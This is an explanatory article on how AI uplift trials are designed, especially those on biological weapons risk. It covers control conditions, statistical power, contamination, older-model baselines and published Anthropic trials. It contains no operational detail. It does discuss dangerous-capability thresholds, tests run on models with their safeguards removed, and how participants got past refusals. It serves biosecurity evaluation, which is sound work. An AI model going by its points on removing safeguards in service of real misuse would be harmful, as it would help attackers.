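# Control conditions, sample sizes and statistical power in AI uplift experiments

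## What does an AI uplift experiment measure?

An AI uplift experiment compares how well two groups of people perform the same task, one with access to an AI system and one without. The systems are nearly always large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have run these trials on software developers, lawyers and customer-service staff. The best-known ones in AI safety concern biology, where governments and AI companies worry that a chatbot might help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Researchers cannot safely test this directly, so participants instead answer difficult questions, draft a plan on paper, or carry out a laboratory procedure with harmless materials.

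Uplift is the change that access to an AI system causes in people's performance on a task, relative to a stated alternative. The alternative has to be stated because a chatbot that helps people much more than a library does may be no better than last year's chatbot. The change can also be negative. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 16 researchers who run these trials, call the word a misnomer because some trials find no improvement. Organizations also use the term differently. According to Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI safety institute ties it to harmful uses, and OpenAI has used it for differences between successive model versions.

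### Why a model's own score is not enough

AI companies already test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and LLMs do very well on the biological ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model in 2025 outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical troubleshooting questions. But a high score doesn't show that anyone with access to the model can get the help an expert virologist would give.

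Experts write benchmark questions, so the questions already contain the right terms and relevant details. A beginner may not know what to ask, and may not notice when the answer is wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why benchmark scores could overstate how much a model helps novices. Another is that much laboratory skill is manual and visual. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes help with knowledge from what it calls real uplift, where an untrained person becomes able to do the work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* criticizes existing tests on similar grounds and concludes that trials with physical work are probably necessary.

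A benchmark score can also underestimate what people achieve with the model, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) argues for testing human participants because a person can rephrase a prompt, correct a mistake and ask a follow-up question, none of which happens in a fixed exam.

A model's score on a set of questions also needs a comparison. The model might answer 80% of them, but anybody with a search engine might do as well. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, therefore argues that a model's usefulness has to be measured against the most accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet. The aim is to measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale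 Biological Attacks*, got troubling answers from the models they tested for RAND, but judged that these generally mirrored what was already online.

### Random assignment, arms and endpoints

A trial assigns access to AI at random because people who already use chatbots differ in other ways from people who don't. They may be younger, keener or better at biology, and any of these could explain a better result. The ideal comparison would be between the same person attempting the task with AI and then again without it, with no memory of the earlier attempt, but that is impossible. Random assignment does not make the two groups identical, but it ensures that they differ in traits such as talent and stubbornness only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a gap chance tends to produce.

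The treatment arm is the group that gets the AI system, and the control arm is the group it is compared with. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, which the research organisation Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, an independent statistician assigned participants to the arms using random numbers from a public source, and the staff who measured the samples did not know which arm each had come from. Participants always know which arm they are in because, as Zhang and colleagues concede, there is no placebo for a chatbot. People who expect help may work differently from people who know they have missed out on it.

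An endpoint is an outcome on which the trial compares the arms. Researchers name the primary endpoint in advance as the test of their main question, which stops them from picking the most flattering result afterwards. Some endpoints are a yes or no, as when Hong and colleagues recorded whether each participant completed all three core laboratory tasks. Others are scores. Mouton and colleagues had specialists rate written plans from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility, then took the geometric mean (the square root of the product) because a plan that fails on either count is a bad plan. A plan with scores of 9 and 1 therefore gets 3, where an ordinary average would give 5.

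The endpoint also limits what anyone can conclude. Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND may have overstated its result by drawing a conclusion about the risk of an attack from an exercise that tested only the ability to write a plan.

The choice of participants also affects what an uplift experiment measures. A novice has little or no practical experience of the work and an expert has professional training in it, but trials draw the line between them differently. Hong and colleagues admitted people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, though half of their participants came from biological fields. OpenAI's experts had a PhD and had worked professionally in a laboratory. These differences matter when a company uses a trial to make a decision. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a system card (the safety document that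 accompanies a new model), one danger threshold concerns significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Yet when Anthropic tested written laboratory protocols for the system card of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, it recruited biologists with PhDs. They may get more out of a model than an undergraduate would, or they may need it less, so a trial on one group doesn't establish how much the model helps the other.

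### Three ways to state the same effect

Take an invented trial with 100 novices. Fifty of them have only the internet, and 10 complete the task. The other fifty have the internet and an LLM, and 20 complete it. The success rates are 20% and 40%, and there are three common ways to compare them:

- **Risk difference:** 40% − 20% = 20 percentage points.
- **Risk ratio:** 40% ÷ 20% = 2.0.
- **Odds ratio:** the odds are successes divided by failures, so (20 ÷ 30) ÷ (10 ÷ 40) = 0.667 ÷ 0.25 = 2.67.

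("Risk" is a leftover from medicine, where the outcome was often a disease or a death. Here it just means the chance of success.)

The odds ratio is easy to misread. People with AI in this trial were twice as likely to succeed, so a headline saying "2.67 times as likely" would be wrong. The risk ratio can stay the same even when far fewer additional people succeed, as might happen on a much harder task. Suppose 1 of 50 controls and 2 of 50 people with AI succeed. The risk ratio is still 2.0 and the odds ratio falls to 2.04, but the risk difference is only 2 points, or one extra success instead of ten. Readers can learn very little from a ratio about how many more people can now do the task unless the control success rate is reported with it.

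These measures suit yes-or-no endpoints. When the endpoint is a score, such as the 10-point accuracy scale that OpenAI used, researchers usually compare the arms' average scores.

### How luck enters

If the LLM in the invented trial made no difference, the same 30 people would have completed the task in either group, and the split of 10 and 20 would be due to chance. If we repeatedly shuffled the 100 people into two groups of fifty, about 4.9% of the shuffles would give a split at least as lopsided, in either direction. This is the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the AI had no effect. People often misread it as the probability that the AI has no effect. The calculation is called Fisher's exact test. Hong and colleagues use a one-sided version, which counts only splits at least this lopsided in favour of the AI arm and would give 2.4% here.

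By convention, a result is statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so the invented trial narrowly qualifies. Kelly and colleagues would use a threshold of 0.005 for a new causal claim, which the trial would not meet.

The confidence interval is more informative. For the 20-point difference, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5 to 37.5 points, which are the true effects that a test at the 5% significance level would not reject. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. On the ratio scale, the interval runs from roughly 1.04 to 3.8. A trial with a hundred people is therefore too small to show whether the LLM has almost no effect or nearly quadruples the success rate.

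Chance can cause two kinds of error in a trial. A false positive is a significant result when the AI has no effect, and with a threshold of 0.05 it happens in at most about one in twenty such trials. A false negative is a failure to detect an effect that exists. Statistical power is the probability of detecting an effect of a stated size. If the true success rates are 20% and 40%, a trial with fifty people per arm has a power of only about 50% to 60%, depending on the test, because an observed gap of exactly 20 points barely reaches significance and about half of all repeat trials would by chance produce a smaller gap.

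A false negative is arguably the worse mistake in a safety decision, because a company might release a model believing it gives no dangerous help. OpenAI acknowledged that its study, with 100 participants, could detect only very large effects. Adding participants increases power, and a formula gives the number needed based on the control group's success rate and the size of effect that matters.

Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran a pilot with ten people at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, argue that participants vary too much in aptitude and motivation for formal hypothesis tests to make sense, and that researchers should record in detail where people get stuck. They are surely right that a test with ten people would reveal little. But random assignment and larger samples are meant to handle variation between people, so this objection seems to me to be more about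 the cost of larger studies than about principle.

### Access is not the same as use

The 20 points in the invented trial are the effect of offering people an LLM, which some will use all day and others will hardly open. If half of the treatment arm ignored the LLM and succeeded at the control rate, 5 out of 25, while the other half used it well and 15 out of 25 succeeded, the total would still be 20 out of 50. The average effect would be 20 points, but the effect among those who used the tool would be 40 points.

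In the trial by Hong and colleagues, use over eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which LLMs process text), and 40% of the treatment arm never uploaded an image, although everyone had taken a four-hour course in using LLMs. Comparing heavy users with light users does not isolate the effect of using LLMs more, because participants chose how much to use them. Heavy users may have been more diligent, or they may have been struggling.

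Drop-outs raise the same difficulty. Of the 153 participants, 25 left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counts them as failures. A second analysis covers only the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. This seems a fairer test of the AI, but it loses some of the protection of random assignment. For instance, if an LLM keeps weaker participants from quitting, the remaining participants in the two arms are no longer alike.

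A trial result therefore reflects both what the model can do and how well people draw it out of the model, which researchers call elicitation. Zhang and colleagues found that LLMs working alone often beat novices who had LLMs to help them, so unpractised users can fail to draw out much of a model's ability. Anthropic now grades some AI-only runs alongside its human arms, which helps to distinguish a weak model from a strong one used badly. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people confuse how well users perform with AI today and how well they would perform a few years after release, once they have had practice. A trial measures current performance, but the decision to release a model often depends on how well users would perform later.

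### The main trials

The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Most of the biological trials are smaller than that. Head counts can also overstate a trial's effective sample size. RAND assigned whole teams to its arms, so its 45 people amount to 15 independent units, of which 12 entered the main comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) gives only a range of group sizes for Anthropic's 2025 planning trial. In Anthropic's scenario trial, all ten participants had the model, so there was no control arm from which to calculate uplift as defined above.

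| Trial | Participants | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 (Mouton and colleagues) | Researchers of mixed backgrounds, in teams of three | 45 people in 15 teams | Written attack plan |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Biologists with PhDs, and students | 50 and 50 | Written research questions |
| Los Alamos, 2025 (Romero-Severson and colleagues) | Staff with no laboratory experience | 10 | Laboratory procedure |
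| Anthropic planning trial, 2025 (Future of Life Institute) | Contractors | Groups of 8–10 | Written acquisition plan |
| Active Site, 2026 (Hong and colleagues) | Novices, mostly undergraduates | 153 | Series of laboratory tasks |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 (Zhang and colleagues) | Novices | 57 | Questions and design problems on a computer |
| Protocol trial, 2026 (Anthropic) | Biologists with PhDs | 28 | Written laboratory protocol |
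| Scenario trial, 2026 (Anthropic) | Biologists with PhDs | 10 | Written scenario |

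## What should an internet-only control group be allowed to use?

The uplift measured for the same LLM depends on what the control group can use. Suppose 40% of novices complete a task with the LLM. If the control group has internet access but no LLM and 20% succeed, the uplift is 20 percentage points. If the control group has last year's chatbot and 35% succeed, the uplift is 5 points. Most published biology trials used an internet-only control, which allows ordinary web resources but no LLM.

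Even a single document can change the result. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with LLMs beat the controls on seven of eight benchmarks. On the eighth, a long virology design problem, the researchers had given every participant the published paper behind the problem, and the controls scored 0.58 against 0.53 for the AI arm, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper turned a literature search into a reading exercise and left less for an LLM to add. (They also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, so the paper may not be the whole explanation.)

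The people who run these trials disagree about what control groups should be allowed to use. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025. They found the first candidates through a quick literature review, asked for further names, and approached 53 people in all. The interviews lasted 30 to 70 minutes, and two annotators independently coded each transcript for recurring themes. The team did not calculate how often the annotators agreed, so the paper is more useful for identifying problems than for estimating how common they are. Ten of the interviewees had worked on only one uplift study, just one came from an AI company, and two of the paper's authors also worked on the Active Site trial.

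According to these interviewees, some studies allow only basic internet search, while others give the control group human experts or different software. One interviewee pointed to trials of Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Programmers had autocomplete long before Copilot, so even a "no AI" control group has some automation, and the measured effect depends on how much automation it has.

### The internet without chatbots

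Participants in an internet-only control arm can usually use search engines, scientific papers, online textbooks and video. These are useful tools. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

The harder decisions are about AI summaries and help from other people. Search engines now place AI-written answers above the ordinary results, so researchers have to remove these answers or tell participants how to avoid them. A control participant who posts a question on a forum may get a personal answer from a biologist, or a reply that somebody pasted from a chatbot. Hong and colleagues therefore let participants read forums but not post, and blocked email and messaging.

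Banning human help in both arms makes the comparison cleaner but less realistic, since a real novice could ask a friend. It probably also raises the measured uplift, because only the AI arm still has something that answers questions.

Romero-Severson and colleagues made the opposite choice in their pilot at Los Alamos. They kept participants apart, but an expert offered help to anyone in either arm who got stuck. The help let more people reach the later steps, where the researchers could watch what went wrong. But it also narrows the gap between the arms if controls get stuck more often, and the researchers warn against taking their controls' fairly high success rate at face value.

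The largest planning trial so far shows a subtler problem with controls. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested a pre-release model at Amazon with 527 non-experts, who wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) scenarios. One group wrote a plan with a traditional search engine and then stopped, and another wrote a plan with the model. A crossover group used the search engine on the first day and revised the same plan with the model on the second.

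The crossover group lets the researchers compare each person's plan before and after getting the model, which controls for differences in talent. But nobody spent a second day revising a plan without the model. Some of the improvement may come from the extra day, so this comparison probably overstates the model's help. A group that revised with only the search engine would have shown how much the extra day contributed. Gupta and colleagues partly guard against this problem by declaring material uplift only if the model also helps people who write a plan from scratch. They found material uplift only for radiological scenarios. In at least one domain, the two comparisons gave significant results in opposite directions.

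### Keeping AI out

Researchers can enforce the internet-only condition with technology or with instructions. Hong and colleagues issued study laptops and blocked LLMs on both the devices and the network. Zhang and colleagues relied mostly on instructions, telling controls to search with Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary. They also logged every LLM call on their own platform, but could not tell from the log whether someone had opened ChatGPT elsewhere. They argue that participants had little reason to cheat, since most of those doing the written tasks were on-site staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers.

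That is plausible, but participants without a bonus may be less motivated than real attackers, who would be highly motivated. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) advise researchers to pay participants in a way that produces similar motivation, for example with bonuses for reaching milestones. As Paskov and colleagues note, these bonuses also give controls a reason to cheat.

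Cheating is also much easier here than in medicine. One interviewee observed that patients in the control arm of a drug trial usually can't get the drug, whereas anybody can get access to a chatbot. Blocking chatbots on the laboratory network doesn't stop participants from using them on their phones elsewhere. The interviewees' remedies included restricted Chromebooks, separate schedules for the two arms, monitoring, and an amnesty after the trial in which participants can admit to using AI without penalty.

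Researchers can use an amnesty to learn how much cheating took place, but they still have to decide what to do about it. If they drop the people who confess, they lose some of the protection of random assignment, as they do when they drop people who leave early. If the controls who cheat are mainly the ones who are struggling, dropping them makes the control arm look stronger than it should, and the trial understates uplift. Dropping them has the opposite effect if the cheaters are mainly the most determined controls.

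Controls can also benefit from AI without using it if a friend in the other arm passes on what the chatbot recommended, which researchers call a spillover. Kelly and colleagues recommend randomizing whole groups of people who interact, so that teammates or classmates are all in the same arm. This prevents much of the spillover but leaves the trial with fewer independent units.

The open internet can also leak answers. A few participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found questions from two public benchmarks posted online in full. The researchers stopped collecting data early on one benchmark and asked participants not to look at the answers for the other. Such leaks help both arms, but they may help controls more if controls do more of their own searching, which would shrink the measured uplift.

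### The arithmetic of contamination

Contamination is the use of the AI system by members of the control arm, and its effect is easy to calculate. Let p₀ be the success rate without AI and p₁ the success rate with it, so that the true uplift is p₁ − p₀. Now suppose that a share c of the controls use AI as effectively as the treatment arm does. The control arm's success rate becomes

(1 − c)p₀ + c·p₁ = p₀ + c(p₁ − p₀).

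Subtracting this from p₁ gives the difference that the trial will measure on average:

(1 − c)(p₁ − p₀).

With c = 20%, the trial sees only 80% of the true effect.

The required sample grows faster than the effect shrinks, because the random error in a difference between two groups falls only with the square root of the number of people. Halving the error takes four times as many participants, so detecting an effect (1 − c) times as large takes roughly 1/(1 − c)² times the sample. The table applies this to true success rates of 20% and 40%.

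| Share of controls using AI | Control success rate | Measured difference | Risk ratio | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20 points | 2.00 | 1.00× |
| 5% | 21% | 19 points | 1.90 | 1.11× |
| 10% | 22% | 18 points | 1.82 | 1.23× |
| 20% | 24% | 16 points | 1.67 | 1.56× |
| 30% | 26% | 14 points | 1.54 | 2.04× |
| 50% | 30% | 10 points | 1.33 | 4.00× |

The sample-size formula is approximate because it ignores the change in the control arm's variability. A success rate of 24% is slightly more variable than one of 20%, so the true multiplier at c = 20% is about 1.65 in this example.

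Low levels of cheating have little effect on the measured difference between groups. Even if the 4 of 76 controls who reported occasional AI use to Hong and colleagues had got its full benefit, the difference would have shrunk by only about 5%. Secret use probably brings less than the full benefit. If a fraction c of controls cheat and get a fraction e of the benefit, the measured difference is (1 − ce) times the true one, so 20% of controls getting a quarter of the benefit would also shrink it by about 5%.

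The measured difference shrinks further if some of the treatment arm ignores the AI. Suppose a share c of the control arm uses AI, and a share u of the treatment arm works without it and succeeds at the same rate as controls who don't use it. The measured difference is then (1 − c − u) times the effect of actually using AI. With both shares at 20%, it is 60% of that effect, and the trial needs about 2.8 times as many people to have the same power as if both shares were zero.

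A researcher who knew c could divide the measured difference by (1 − c) to recover the true effect on average, which would turn 16 points back into 20. But this would also widen the confidence interval by the same factor, so it wouldn't restore any of the lost power. And c is hard to know when the only evidence is what participants admit.

Contamination can also make a dangerous model look safer, because control participants who secretly use AI shrink the measured difference between the groups. In a drug trial, the same bias is at least a cautious mistake, since it makes the drug look less effective.

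### Does anyone still work without AI?

Even a perfectly enforced internet-only condition may not match any real situation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives "2023 level online resources", a phrase it takes from Anthropic, as one way to define the control condition, but nobody can browse the internet of 2023 anymore. Search engines now answer questions with AI, word processors and email programs come with AI assistants, and search results include pages written by chatbots. Hiding the AI summaries does not remove those pages, so controls still get a little AI help indirectly and the measured uplift comes out slightly low. Researchers could restrict controls to a list of approved sites, but this would also cut them off from useful new papers and videos, which would raise the estimate.

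Controls who normally use AI may also be worse at working without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People who lost access to AI after using it for about ten minutes performed worse and gave up more often than people who had not been given it. These tasks were short, so the result may not carry over to eight weeks in a laboratory. But if years of daily use have a similar effect, today's controls do worse than similar people would have done before chatbots existed, and an internet-only trial overstates what AI adds.

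The main argument for keeping an internet-only control is that it measures the total contribution of AI. A government that wants to know whether LLMs have made biological weapons easier to build needs to compare a world with LLMs to a world without them, even when nearly everyone has a chatbot. An internet-only control also gives trials from different years a roughly common reference point. If each trial only compared a new model with the previous one, a large total increase could go unnoticed because each step looked harmless. Finally, the total effect is normally larger than the effect of the latest upgrade, so a trial needs fewer participants to detect it.

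The argument against barring the control group from using AI is that few real actors lack it. A company deciding whether to release a model wants to know what would change if it held the model back. In that case, a would-be attacker would probably use another company's model rather than rely on Google searches alone. For that decision, the gap between the AI arm and internet-only controls therefore overstates the marginal risk.

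Both arguments seem right, but they concern different decisions. Large uplift over the internet alone is a good reason to worry about LLMs in general and to want safeguards on all of them, but a much weaker reason to think that releasing one more model makes things worse.

### What the AI arm gets

"Access to AI" is no more precise than "access to the internet", partly because researchers can leave a model's safeguards on or remove them. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. Removing safeguards raises the estimated uplift above what the public product would give, but it makes sense if the aim is to measure how much a model could help someone who gets past the safeguards.

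When a model's safeguards are on, refusals lower the uplift estimate, though perhaps not by much. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with LLMs gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards. This figure may overstate how easy it was, because participants may not mention every refusal and a model can give a vague answer without openly refusing.

Researchers must also decide how many models to provide. Zhang and colleagues, like Hong and colleagues, offered models from several companies, as a real user could get. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that people with several models can ask one to check another's work. The uplift estimate then tends to be higher than it would be for any single model, and no company can tell from it how much its own model contributed.

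Training participants to use AI also raises the uplift estimate because it improves elicitation, which is desirable for most safety questions. One interviewee expected little uplift for a person who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. However, a course given only to the AI arm might also teach some biology, which would inflate the difference between the arms. Hong and colleagues avoided this by training all participants before assigning them to arms.

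Outside developers also take time to build useful tools on top of a model. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, published an essay in which a co-author of the Active Site trial gives this delay as one reason a trial could underestimate a model's real-world capability.

### When the model changes during the trial

According to that essay, four new frontier models launched during the eight weeks of the Active Site trial. Hong and colleagues gave participants GPT-5 at the 28th of 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 at the 35th, so people did most of their work with older models. The result is an average over a changing set of models, and it probably understates the effect the newest ones would have had if they had been available from the start. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through their study, but only 11% of participants used it and the researchers found no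 significant effect on the results.

Companies also change models without announcing it. An interviewee who was preparing a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a model at first ran code and installed software, but later refused far more often, even though its name hadn't changed. A change like that lowers the measured uplift, and the researchers may never learn why.

If an update reaches everyone in the AI arm at the same time, the comparison between the arms remains fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. People who join the trial in different months receive different versions of the product but are analysed as if they had received the same treatment, so the final estimate may not match the effect of any one version.

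Kelly and colleagues recommend pinning the model, which means using one exact version throughout the trial. This gives a clear result for that version, but it may be obsolete by the time the paper appears. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the Active Site transcripts for SecureBio and RAND. They found that the mid-2025 models had often given participants wrong advice and that models from 2026 were more accurate. Pinning would have made the original estimate clearer, but no more current.

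### Participants who know which arm they are in

Blinding means hiding from people which arm a participant belongs to. Researchers can't blind the participants themselves because there is no placebo for a chatbot. Controls who feel disadvantaged may give up early, which inflates the measured uplift, or work harder to prove themselves, which reduces it. In the AI arm, confidence in the tool can keep people going or make them careless.

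So the direction of the bias is uncertain, and the best evidence comes from the Active Site surveys. Between the second and eighth weeks, controls became more convinced that an LLM would have helped them, while people who had LLMs became less convinced that it did. Both arms reported similar effort and frustration throughout, so there is little sign that controls were discouraged by not having an LLM.

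Expectations are a nuisance if researchers want to measure what the model itself can do, but Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers need not always treat them as one. People outside a trial also know when they are using AI, so if confidence in a chatbot keeps a novice working on a difficult task for another month, that is part of the technology's effect.

Researchers can at least blind the people who score the results. Hong and colleagues did this for their laboratory samples, and Gupta and colleagues did it for the experts who graded their written plans, but blinding works less well for prose. Zhang and colleagues found that answers from the AI arm were about 38 words longer on average and much more likely to contain step-by-step lists. An expert who reads dozens of plans could learn to recognize that style and score it higher for fluency or lower for sounding like a chatbot. Asking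 graders to guess which arm each plan came from would show whether the blinding had worked.

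## When should a new model be compared with an older one?

An internet-only control doesn't show how much a new model adds to the AI models people can already use. To measure that, researchers need an older-model control, in which participants are allowed to use an earlier or already available AI model.

Suppose 10% of novices complete a task with the internet alone, 30% with an older model and 36% with a new one. The new model raises the completion rate by 26 percentage points compared with the internet alone, but by only 6 points compared with the older model. A company could honestly publish either figure.

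The smaller difference is also much harder to measure. The table shows how many people each arm needs for 90% power at a one-sided 5% significance level, calculated with a standard formula.

| Comparison | Difference | Risk ratio | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model against internet | 20 points | 3.0 | 65 |
| New model against internet | 26 points | 3.6 | 41 |
| New model against older model | 6 points | 1.2 | about 1,050 |

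Detecting a 6-point gap takes about 26 times as many people as detecting a 26-point gap. This is mainly because halving a gap quadruples the sample needed, and 6 points is a bit less than a quarter of 26. Success rates of 30% and 36% also vary more by chance than a rate of 10% does.

Few organizations could afford such a trial. According to the essay METR published, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million for 153 people. At the same cost per person, a trial with two arms of 1,050 people each would cost about $26 million. The real figure would be lower because most of a trial's costs are fixed. Still, even Amazon's planning trial had only 527 people.

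A direct comparison of two models needs 2,100 people in total. Testing each model against the internet in its own trial and then subtracting one uplift from the other needs about 5,900 for the same power, or 1,480 in each of the four arms. The subtraction gives the right answer on average (26 − 20 = 6), but the result contains the random error of four groups instead of two.

### Which decisions need which answer

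Governments mostly need to know the total uplift from LLMs, for instance when they decide how much to spend on vaccines or whether every sufficiently capable LLM should have safeguards against biological misuse. A company deciding whether to release one more chatbot needs to know how much uplift it would add beyond existing models.

To measure how much a new model adds, researchers have to give the control group the older model in the form attackers could actually get. If that model normally refuses dangerous requests but researchers test it with its safeguards removed, the control group's result will be too high and the new model's contribution will look too small.

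Comparing a new model only with existing ones can also miss the uplift that the models provide together. If five companies have equally capable models, any one of which would raise novices' success rate from 10% to 36%, each company can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing, because attackers could use one of the other four. Yet together the models have raised the success rate by 26 percentage points. A small increment is therefore a decent argument for one company's release, but a bad one against rules that would apply to all companies at once.

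In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting access to the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But it does not assess this risk as higher than for other models already on the market.

Publishing a model's weights calls for more caution, because anyone can remove the safeguards and the company can never recall the copies. The natural control is the best model people can already download, since a hosted model with working safeguards is less useful to an attacker.

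Even a correct estimate of the increment can mislead here. Suppose the older model in the example is hosted and has weak safeguards. Its owner could strengthen them next year, or withdraw the model, and push attackers back towards 10%. That would no longer work if somebody had published the weights of the 36% model in the meantime. The release would add 6 points immediately, but it would also make the older model's 20 points impossible to reverse. Anyone deciding whether to release downloadable weights therefore needs both numbers beforehand.

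### Small steps that add up

When each trial compares a new model only with the one before it, a large total change can go unnoticed. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem, after the story of the frog that stays in slowly heating water.

Suppose three more releases in the example also add 6 points each, raising the success rate from 30% to 36%, 42%, 48% and 54%. The company runs a separate trial for each of the four steps, with 41 people per arm. Each trial has only about 14% power, and more than half the time none of the four detects an improvement. A trial of the same size comparing the last model with an internet-only control would detect the 44-point difference almost every time.

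Companies can also miss small gains between models by not running trials. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the company may omit uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. Anthropic has made such judgements about other models, concluding in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance beyond its most capable one, and in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5.

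Skipping a trial on these grounds is reasonable if the reference model was itself tested in a proper trial. If the company keeps replacing the reference with newer models that it never tested with people, small differences between models can add up again.

Researchers can keep the reference point fixed by including two arms in every trial, one with internet access only and one with the same old model. Downloadable models suit the second arm because nobody can change or retire the researchers' copy. For closed models, the interviewees suggested that companies guarantee access to fixed versions.

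A company can also use a fixed date as its baseline. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic stated that it measures uplift relative to what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. This counts small gains that add up over many releases, but researchers can no longer give a control group the internet of 2023. And if nearly every current model gives large uplift over the tools of 2023, the comparison doesn't help a company distinguish one release from the next.

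Anthropic does not repeat the 2023 comparison when describing its measurements for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. As quoted in the cards, the danger thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, don't contain a date either. A model meets the threshold for known weapons (CB-1) if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and the definition includes no baseline for comparison.

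The threshold for novel weapons (CB-2) used similar language until Anthropic conceded, in the Mythos Preview card, that on a very literal reading many models already gave significant help. By June, the company had redefined CB-2 so that a model meets it if it can substitute for the scarce human experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. World-leading specialists are a more stable reference point than an older model, but there are very few of them to include in a trial.

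### What Anthropic has compared its models with

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed one uplift trial for Anthropic and none for six other developers, although OpenAI had published one the year before. Anthropic has since reported several more, all small, with comparison groups that vary from trial to trial.

| Model tested | Task | People with the model | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
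| Opus 4 (2025) | Written acquisition plan | 8–10 | Internet only, 8–10 |
| Opus 4.5 (2025) | Written virology protocol | 10 | Internet only, 11 |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Written virology protocol | 12 | Internet only, 6; Opus 4.6, 10 |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Written biological scenario | 10 | None |
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Written chemical scenario | 7 | Internet only, 3 |
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Written biological scenario | 5 teams of three | None described |

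In the Opus 4 trial, contractors had up to two days to write their plans, which the consulting firm Deloitte graded. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 reports that, after this trial and its other tests, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave dangerous uplift. Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards. This was a sensible response to weak evidence, because trials with groups of eight to ten people can rarely rule out much.

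The reported uplift for Opus 4.5 was 1.97-fold among PhD-level biologists. This ratio compares the scores of 10 people with the model and 11 without, so its uncertainty must be wide.

The Mythos Preview protocol trial comes closest to the three-rate example because it had both kinds of control. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol. Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point rubric and counted critical failures of 18 possible kinds, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic describes the Mythos Preview protocols as significantly better than those from the internet-only arm, but only as better "on average" than those written with Opus 4.6.

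Anthropic's text does not give the average number of critical failures in the internet-only arm. An unofficial wiki page, jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, puts it at 11.6, but this may be inexact because the page's figure for Opus 4.6 differs slightly from Anthropic's. If it is roughly right, participants using Mythos Preview averaged about seven fewer critical failures than those with only the internet and about two fewer than those using Opus 4.6. Anthropic claims significance only for the larger difference, as would be expected with so few participants.

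Scores of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it have also been reported for this trial, but they are not in the card's text and are hard to interpret without knowing what they are fractions of. The text also lacks confidence intervals for the average numbers of failures and an explanation of how Anthropic assigned people to the arms.

The trial's decision threshold doesn't depend on any of the control arms. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people with Mythos Preview had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, whether the internet-only arm had averaged 5 or 15. This threshold makes sense if the question is whether people with the model can do the dangerous task at all, but it doesn't measure what the model contributed.

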